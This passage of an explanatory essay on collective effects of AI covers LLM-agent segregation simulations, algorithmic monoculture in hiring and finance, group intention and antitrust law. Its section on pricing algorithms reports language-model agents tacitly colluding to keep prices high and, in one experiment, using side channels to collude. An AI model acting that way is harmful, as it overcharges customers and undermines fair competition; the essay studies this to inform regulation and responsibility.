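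Four different motives all widened the gap. One need not involve dislike, since a household that expects its neighbours to leave may go early to avoid being the last. As Schelling argued, someone who saw only the departures could not confidently tell this motive from prejudice. Records of what households did help a little, because those that expected others to leave went earlier, after about 7 half-years on average instead of nearly 11.

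In the first row, white households left faster even when nobody had given them a preference. The models may have drawn on training text about American cities in that period, in which case the simulation started with part of what it was meant to explain. The records also showed that one sentence did not work as intended. It said that getting to know new neighbours improved the family's opinion of them, which should have encouraged contact. But households with that sentence directed 34 per cent of their actions towards neighbours, compared with 43 per cent without it, and the gap barely changed.

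*SocioVerse2* (2026) models Chicago's population of about 2.7 million with 19,235 agents. Its designers expect the simulated households to sort themselves until they match the city's real segregation in 2010, and then stop. But the program limits how many households of each race can move and how many can enter a district, to prevent runaway sorting. If the simulated city settles near the real figure, these limits may be much of the reason. A fair test would be to remove them and see where the sorting stops.

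*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) changes the model so that residents care about crowding instead of group membership. It places 225 agents in nine blocks with room for 50 each. Residents are happiest when their block is half full, but they prefer a block slightly over half full to one equally far under. Suppose one block holds 20 people, each with satisfaction 0.80, and another holds 30, each with 0.90. Someone who moves from the first to the second gains 0.08, while the other 49 people lose a total of 1.36.

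Language models handled this conflict differently. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put their own satisfaction first, though they did so less when agents could post messages on a public board. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 tended to protect the group's satisfaction even when this lowered their own. The instructions asked every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the total, so the agents that favored the group were partly following instructions. Still, changing the model changed the collective results, even with the same rules and the same city.

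### What simulated populations can show

Simulations of this kind serve two purposes, which need different evidence. The Chicago and mid-century studies use language models in place of people, so their results matter only to the extent that the models choose homes as people do. Ashery and colleagues don't need that assumption because they studied how language models themselves behave in groups. Their agents resemble the AI systems that companies deploy much more closely than simulated households resemble families.

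Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, propose a four-level scale for judging what a simulation can explain. The lowest level is a sandbox with no particular target. The second is a simulation that reproduces a defined pattern. The third adds a proposal about which parts of the simulation correspond to the real causes, and the fourth adds evidence for that proposal. Reproducing a pattern does little to show what causes it, because many different causes can produce the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues cite a review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on whether the output seemed believable. They also object that researchers often show that each agent works properly and treat this as evidence that the simulated society does.

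Liu and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which gives better evidence than reproducing a pattern, but only about the simulated world. In another of their simulations, a game about contributing to a shared project, different wordings of the same dislike of unfairness pushed contributions in opposite directions. Moving a sentence within the description could also change its effect. A finding that depends on where a sentence appears is a weak basis for predicting what families will do, but it may still matter to someone who runs AI agents, because those agents also act on written instructions.

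A simulation can show that a collective failure is possible in deployed systems and help trace its cause. It can't show how common the failure is, because real agents use different models, have tools and owners, and deal with some partners far more often than others. Researchers also can't assume that a critical mass measured in one system applies to another. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, successive versions of one model, differed in how easily a committed minority could change a convention. A company that measured this for its own agents would have to measure it again after every update.

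### Threshold effects among the risks of interacting AI

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute for communication systems in Berlin, lists 17 risks that could arise when AI agents interact. The risks come from earlier research and two imagined scenarios, one about electricity grids and one about welfare offices, so the list doesn't show how likely each risk is. The study groups the risks into seven categories, such as start-up risks, which depend on early events, and exit risks, which arise when agents leave.

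These categories do not separate threshold effects from other mechanisms. A threshold effect requires agents that respond to how many others have already acted. Four of the 17 risks fit that description well, each in a different category, but any of these four risks could also have another cause.

| Risk | As a threshold effect | With another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Trading agents sell once enough others have sold | They all react to the same news |
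| Initial signal propagation | An office distrusts a citizen once several other offices do | Every office automatically copies the first label |
| Echo chambers | Agents leave a group when too few members agree with them | An operator assigns them to separate groups |
| Emergent distrust | Each departure makes the system less useful, so others leave | A scandal drives everyone out at once |

Emergent distrust is the clearest case. In the welfare scenario, citizens who feel that the system treats them unfairly stop dealing with it, and software agents acting for them might eventually do the same. If a system is useful mainly because others use it, each departure can give others more reason to leave, as in a bank run. Echo chambers most closely resemble Schelling's segregation model, with people sorting by opinion instead of race.

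Another risk, which Darius and colleagues call strategic misalignment, is a borderline case. Agents sensibly adapt to how a system already behaves and so reinforce that behavior, much as agents in the naming game keep using the letter everyone else uses. A threshold helps explain how such a pattern could be overturned, but not necessarily how it began.

Most of the other risks do not require agents to respond to how many others have already acted. Mismanagement of shared resources is usually a social dilemma, where no agent needs to wait for others to act first. A fishery may collapse once its stock falls below a certain level, but that threshold is in the fish population and need not exist in the agents' decisions. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects rivals to respond to a price cut. Inadequate communication can ruin a joint task even if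 no agent tracks how many others have acted.

An operator can often identify the mechanism at work by changing what agents see. If trading agents still sell together when they can't observe one another's trades, they are not herding in Granovetter's sense, and hiding the trades will not prevent the joint selling. If they stop selling together, the operator can restore the information and add a few agents that always sell, one at a time. A steady rise in selling would suggest that each agent has a limited influence on the rest, while a sudden jump would reveal a critical mass, at least for that set of agents on that day.

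## Many decisions made by the same model

Trading agents that cannot see one another's trades may still all sell on the same morning because they run on the same model. This is an effect of monoculture, in which many separate decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

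Monoculture can do harm even when people or firms don't affect one another's choices. Ten employers who have never heard of one another can turn away the same person because they bought the same software. In contrast, arms races, overfishing and tipping all depend on such influence, as did the shared preference for one letter that language models developed by playing a naming game.

### One applicant and ten employers

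Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good candidates. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular good candidate is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they use the same model and make identical errors, the chance is one in ten. The table shows what happens when 1,000 good candidates each apply to all ten employers.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
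|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Candidates with at least one | 651 | 100 |
| Candidates with ten | Practically none | 100 |

An inspector who visited the employers one at a time would find an error rate of 10 per cent in both cases. The inspector would have to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next to see the difference.

Even a small overlap between models' errors can greatly increase the share of good candidates whom every employer rejects. Suppose ten employers use different models, each of which rejects 10 per cent of good candidates. Suppose also that 1 good candidate in 100 has such an unusual career that every model rejects them, and that the models' other errors are independent. The correlation between any two employers' errors is only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Yet about 1 good candidate in 100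 gets ten rejections, which is 100 million times the rate if all errors were independent.

One employer could prevent most of the harm in the extreme case. If it went back to recruiters who make as many mistakes as the model, but different ones, the share of good candidates with ten rejections would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The vendor could do even more by correcting the model. So this harm is not structural on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's looser wording. But an employer may have no reason to go back to recruiters.

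### Why firms adopt a model that leaves them worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm and yet make worse decisions overall. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or the algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

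Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings in which bigger mistakes are less likely. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
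|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and the quality of their hires averages 1.236, compared with 1.241 if both had used their own evaluators. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a social dilemma can produce a monoculture, even though the shared errors that follow require no further interaction between the firms.

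The loss occurs because the second firm no longer gets an independent evaluation. If the shared algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. With separate evaluators, this happens only if both make a mistake. In this example, the firms miss the best candidate 12.7 per cent of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6 per cent with separate evaluators.

The theorem requires two conditions:

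- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either one is better on average than the person in second place.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and for three candidates when evaluators' errors follow a bell curve. They can fail in other cases. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

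The loss may also be small. In the example above it is about half of 1 per cent, and it arises only if the algorithm finds the best candidate between about 59 and 61 per cent of the time. A more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4 per cent.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choices would achieve, for any number of firms. The proof assumes that no hire has a negative value and, roughly, that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A model that consistently ranks one group too low can violate the second assumption. The guarantee then weakens,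 and it disappears if the bias is extreme.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Employers could avoid making identical errors by buying models from different companies, but only if those models fail on different people. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from several models failing together. A regulator can find the first risk by counting a vendor's customers, but must compare the models' mistakes to find the second.

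*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

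Later studies mostly found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical correlation between human forecasters' errors is 0.1 to 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two versions of Gemini. By a standard formula, six judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as two independent judges. But the correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07, so a less accurate model may still add information that another leading model would not.

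Average correlations can also hide the worst cases, as in the example of the unusual careers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 per cent. A common statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.1 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company. A few of these questions may have had a faulty answer key, which would make every good model appear to fail.

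Some evidence also counts against a general convergence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models' deviations on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, while correlations in a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The two studies used different model versions and measures, but the contrast suggests that a buyer who wants independent opinions has to test the models on the task in question.

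Models can agree for good reasons. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared the hiring decisions of ten models before and after post-training, and found that the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. The paper attributes the closer agreement mainly to qualifications such as skills and degree subject, which employers have good reason to consider. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less likely to call back older applicants. The applicants whom every model rejected therefore probably included both unsuitable candidates and people harmed by a shared bias.

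### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played the games like the employer's current staff. An applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days, so a second employer usually judged the same game results as the first.

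Ten per cent of the people who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average. If rejections were independent at that rate, only about 1 in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected for all of them. In their own comparison, which allows for differences between positions, Bommasani and colleagues also found more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce.

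They attribute the excess to the shared vendor, partly because no such excess appeared in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would reject some of the same people. Their study did not test whether the games predict job performance, so it cannot separate shared mistakes from shared good judgement.

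The monoculture was also incomplete. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people apply for only a few jobs. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

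### A narrower range of research

Scientists who choose their own topics may still choose similar ones if the same kind of tool makes some topics easier. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI, and its labels largely matched those of human experts in a sample.

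Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Hao and colleagues measured breadth by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then calculating how much of that space a random batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

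The main reason seems to be data. AI was most common in areas that already had a lot of it, while a topic's popularity and funding priority explained almost nothing. This is only partly a case of monoculture, because the scientists used many different methods, from simple statistical tools to language models. These methods all need data, which can draw scientists towards the same problems even if they pay no attention to one another.

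The study's abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but the comparison shows only that AI papers are more tightly clustered than other papers, not that science as a whole has become narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, and if scientists produced them in addition to the work they would have done anyway, these papers could not have narrowed the overall range of topics.

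Hao and colleagues also concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner and would have published more than their peers even without it. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields, also found that AI-based research concentrated on fewer topics, and that it was more likely to be retracted. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel on average, though this depended on how researchers used it. Both findings can be true, because papers can each contain something new while all covering the same topic, such as protein structures.

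The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar subjects, while highly capable AI encourages them to explore new ones. Most of the evidence from Hao and colleagues predates today's most capable systems, and they call their findings on generative AI preliminary.

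### Common models in finance

Shared errors in hiring affect the same people repeatedly, but in finance the problem is that many firms make the same error on the same day. Suppose that each of 100 funds has a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly deciding to sell a sound bond on any given day. If their errors are independent, about five funds sell each day and others can easily buy. If they share a model, nobody sells on most days, but on one day in 20 all 100 try to sell at once. The average amount of selling is the same in both cases, but the market crashes only when the funds share a model.

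Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) call this danger "model uniformity" in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system. They list five sources of such threats and link model uniformity to four. Institutions that rely on similar models build up similar holdings, so one shock hurts them all. They also react to the shock in similar ways, which does more damage when they have borrowed heavily. If people discover that a popular model is faulty, its users may all rush to sell assets that are hard to sell quickly.

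Monoculture only starts such a crisis. Once prices fall, funds that never used the model may have to sell too, and the damage then spreads through interactions between funds. An investigator who looked only at the later stages might blame panic and overlook the model behind the first sales.

The problem is older than modern AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that financiers learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and that four companies already supply more than half of the market for risk-management systems. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar credit assessment methods "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". The report therefore argues only that AI may worsen an existing weakness. It identifies which dangers AI could increase but does not estimate by how much. It also acknowledges that AI could help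 institutions manage risk.

### Might a shared, accurate model still be better?

Using different models is not worthwhile if they are all bad. Suppose the ten employers replace models that each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good candidates with a shared one that wrongly rejects 2 per cent. Among 1,000 good candidates who apply to all ten, wrongful rejections fall from 1,000 to 200. But the same 20 people receive all 200, whereas before almost nobody was rejected by all ten employers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for one person to be rejected ten times than for ten people to be rejected once each. For somebody who needs a job, ten rejections are probably much more than ten times as bad as one.

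Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that such examples ignore the number of jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a model, though sharing one changes who those ten are. Once the first firm has hired its top-ranked candidate, the candidate it ranked second may be the next firm's first choice.

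Kim and colleagues found both effects in their hiring simulations. They first let 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3 per cent if firms had chosen at random. With a single shared model, the figure would be 75 per cent. But when each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better under a shared model, because the most favoured applicants had many offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled the chance of getting a job, whereas it raised the chance sevenfold when firms chose at random.

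The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers works for jobs, where the number of places is fixed, but not for every decision. A bank that wrongly refuses one person a loan need not lend the money to someone else, and missing one patient's tumour does not lead a hospital to find another patient's. In such cases, a shared error can increase the total number of people who go without loans or treatment.

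Their answer to the worry about long-term exclusion also depends on how vendors behave. They argue that any decent algorithm will rank candidates differently once they gain experience or qualifications, so the same people need not lose every year. That is reasonable in principle, but pymetrics judged people for 330 days on a single set of games.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Many independent judges can find good candidates whom any one of them would miss, and a single model may keep choosing familiar types of people without learning about others. They suggest combining many models into one that, for example, averages their scores. Every firm could then use the same ranking and still benefit from several models, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether this is practical.

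The measurements of shared errors make that remedy look weaker. Averaging removes the mistakes that models make separately but keeps the ones they share, so combining six leading models may achieve little more than combining two independent ones. The measurements also weaken the case for spreading customers among the leading companies.

In hiring, a shared model that is clearly more accurate will often be the better choice if rejected applicants have another way to reach a human recruiter. The case for using different models is stronger in finance, where a hundred simultaneous errors do far more damage than the same hundred spread over several weeks. A shared model there has to be accurate in a crisis as well as on ordinary days, but its training data may contain few examples of crises because they are rare.

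## Whether a group can intend what no member intends, and who answers for it

When a hundred funds sell the same bond on one morning because they run the same model, reporters may write that the market decided to sell. No fund manager decided that, so the phrase seems to describe an intention that no one holds. It may be only a figure of speech, or a group may be able to have an intention that none of its members shares. If groups sometimes have such intentions, a group may have to answer for a harm even when every member has a good excuse.

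### How a board can adopt a plan that every director rejects

Suppose the three directors of an AI company are deciding whether to release a model. They agree to release it only if its tests were thorough, its safeguards work and the company could withdraw it quickly.

| | Thorough tests? | Working safeguards? | Quick withdrawal? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
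| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes the release, each for a different reason. But if the board votes on the conditions one at a time, each passes two to one, and the directors' own rule commits the board to releasing the model. If the board votes directly on the release, the directors unanimously reject it, which contradicts the board's votes on the conditions. If only the first two conditions applied, Ana would favour the release, but Ben and Chloe would still outvote her. Philosophers call this conflict between the two ways of voting the discursive dilemma.

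A board can easily vote on the conditions first. It may approve the tests in March and the safeguards in May, and by June the release seems to follow from those votes. It may also have to give a regulator its reasons, which is awkward if they support the opposite decision.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way. To be consistent, a group has to relax one of these requirements, for instance by letting its votes on the conditions settle the conclusion. Its view on a question may then differ from that of most or even all of its members.

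In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly reliably. A company can meet this standard if it keeps track of its commitments and corrects contradictions between them, whereas a crowd at a bus stop can't. They add that a group agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it takes.

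List extended the comparison to AI in the 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Companies and some AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents, and List tentatively argues that both could qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to somebody else. The second option is much easier to check, because an inspector can read an insurance contract but has no agreed test for moral agency.

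Others think that talk of group intentions is only shorthand. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that when we ascribe an attitude to a group, we indirectly ascribe it to its members. That works for "the staff want a pay rise" but not for the board, since no director wants the release. A defender of the shorthand view can reply that a longer description leaves nothing out: two directors accepted each condition, and under the board's rule that was enough for the release.

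List and Pettit agree that a group is nothing more than its members and how they are organised. They argue that we can predict what a group will do from its commitments when we can't from its members' wishes. If new directors with quite different opinions produced the same majorities, the board would still release the model. This is a good reason to speak of the board's intention, but it doesn't excuse the directors. Although none of them wants the release, each can see that the votes are leading to it and could ask the board to reconsider.

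### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Pricing algorithms are a harder case because no board connects them. In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs could learn to set high prices without instructions to do so. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible price in each situation and updates it based on the resulting profit. They learned to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raise their prices again. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so many people doubted that firms would use them.

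Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed both obstacles by using language models, which need no further training. Two agents, each pricing for a different seller, played 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The plain-language instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of cooperating with the rival and no mention that the rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

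Each unit cost a seller 1 to supply. In a single round of ordinary competition both sellers would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. The experiment's demand formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.65, second charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

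A seller who thought only about the next round would cut its price, so high prices last only if sellers expect a cut to reduce their later profits.

With GPT-4, prices ended up well above the competitive level. When the instructions reminded the agents that lower prices sell more, the agents charged 1.69 on average. When the instructions merely repeated the importance of profit, the agents charged more and earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Fish and colleagues repeated the second version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices were still above the competitive level, with an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.

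The agents' written plans partly explain this. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about 0.04. Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by telling them that early profit was better than late profit, but the agents charged almost exactly the same prices as before and wrote about price wars more often.

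Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond this set-up. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. In an experiment by the company Andon Labs, agents that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. There is less evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This fits the experiments, but the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software.

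The first reading, that no intention exists at any level, fits Q-learning fairly well, because the program stores scores for prices and contains nothing resembling a plan to keep customers paying more. This reading fits the language models less well. If changing a model's written plan to avoid a price war changes the price, the plan at least functions as an intention. But each agent has its own plan, so this is not a group intention.

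The two agents also do not form a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, because they have no shared procedure for making decisions and nobody would notice or correct a contradiction between them. "The algorithms conspired" is therefore shorthand at best. But "no one intended high prices" is also incomplete if each seller has handed its pricing to a system that plans to keep prices up.

The reminder about lower prices can reduce the harm even when only one seller's agent has it. When one agent had the reminder, the other charged less than it did when neither had it. Both still charged more than the competitive price, and the agent with the reminder earned more than its rival.

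### What the law counts as an agreement

High prices are legal in themselves under American competition law, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement can be unspoken, but it requires a meeting of minds. Two shopkeepers who watch each other's prices and separately decide not to cut their own have not made an agreement, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

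Shared pricing software complicates this, because each competitor has a contract with the same supplier. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub, the contracts as spokes, and any agreement among the competitors themselves as the rim. Much depends on whether the competitors have such an agreement, because courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself but judge an ordinary contract with a supplier by its effect on competition.

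In the Ninth Circuit case *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, guests sued over Las Vegas hotels' use of the same price-recommendation software. The hotels had adopted it at different times over about a decade and could reject its recommendations, although the supplier advertised that customers accepted 90 per cent of them. The guests did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The court ruled in August 2025 that separate purchases of the same software, followed by higher prices, were not enough to show an antitrust violation.

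In July 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case against casino hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), it did so because the guests alleged that the hotels gave current, non-public data on prices and occupancy to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The ruling does not find that the hotels broke the law. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, write that it arguably puts the two courts in conflict. The Supreme Court had declined to review the Las Vegas case earlier in the year. But the guests' different allegations about data may explain much of the difference in outcome.

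Regulators have also focused on data. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, accepted a settlement with the US Justice Department in November 2025. Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, described the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, cannot report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

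States have gone further, with mixed success. The California Legislature's *AB 325* makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that an algorithm is common if it has two or more users and uses competitors' data. The law, which took effect in January 2026, also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs need only show that a conspiracy is plausible and need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. In New York, a federal court blocked part of a law on algorithmic rent-setting, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November.

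These changes make it harder for competitors to hide an agreement behind a supplier. They do much less about sellers who each choose a language model separately and give it only public prices. Such sellers have no agreement with one another (no "rim"), and the ban on using a common algorithm in a conspiracy still requires a conspiracy. Glad suggests that a language model could become a hub because many AI companies train their models on what users type. If competitors knew that their confidential data would shape the advice their rivals received, the model might connect them. Prices still rose when Fish and colleagues excluded this possibility by keeping their agents' queries out of training.

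Glad looks for intent in the people who chose to feed the system and follow its advice. This covers an executive who knowingly uses software to do what would be illegal in person, but not a shopkeeper who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion and gets a firm no. Fish and colleagues got that answer from GPT-4. Several such shopkeepers could act in good faith and still collectively overcharge their customers.

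### Many hands and degrees of fault

In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in government. Many officials contribute to a policy, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who had little control over the result, while blaming everybody treats a clerk the same as a minister. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they were free to act otherwise. He was suspicious of the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Leaders of AI companies also use this excuse to defend their part in the AI race.

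When the law requires one guilty person, a company can avoid conviction for a failure that involved many people. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, officers assumed somebody had closed them, and the company had not fitted a warning light on the bridge. The official inquiry blamed the company at every level, but the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because English law required a senior individual who was personally guilty, and the prosecutors could not prove there was one.

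Parliament changed that rule in 2007. An organisation can now be guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior managers played a substantial part. A court can therefore hold a company like the ferry operator at fault without deciding whether it had a mind of its own or claiming that it intended anyone to drown.

Individuals can be at fault without intending harm, too. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes four degrees of fault. Applied to a shop owner who uses an AI agent to set prices, they would look roughly like this:

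| Degree | The shop owner's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Uses the agent in order to keep prices above the competitive level |
| Knowledge | Wants only to save time, but is practically certain that prices will rise this way |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious risk that they will, and ignores it without good reason |
| Negligence | Is unaware of the risk, but a careful owner would have noticed it |

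These are degrees of fault, and liability also requires a forbidden act. Section 1 forbids agreements, so a reckless owner who has agreed with nobody does not break it. Lowering the required degree of fault would leave this gap open. To close it, legislators would have to forbid something else, such as using an agent without testing how it behaves against competitors.

Negligence is also hard to establish when many parties contribute to a harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a person is careless for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose 1,000 firms could prevent a loss of $1 million by each spending $100 on a precaution. Together they should spend the $100,000. But if the precaution works only when nearly all of them take it, one firm's $100 prevents nothing while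 the others do nothing, so no firm is careless under the formula. A rule that requires every firm to take the precaution avoids this problem.

### Iris Young and responsibility without blame

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for the guilty party was the wrong way to begin with some injustices. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who is about to become homeless. Sandy's landlord has sold the building, the flats near her job are too expensive, and she can't raise a deposit for the one she does find. The people she deals with are mostly decent and obey the law. Young calls this structural injustice because it results from many people pursuing their own ends within accepted rules.

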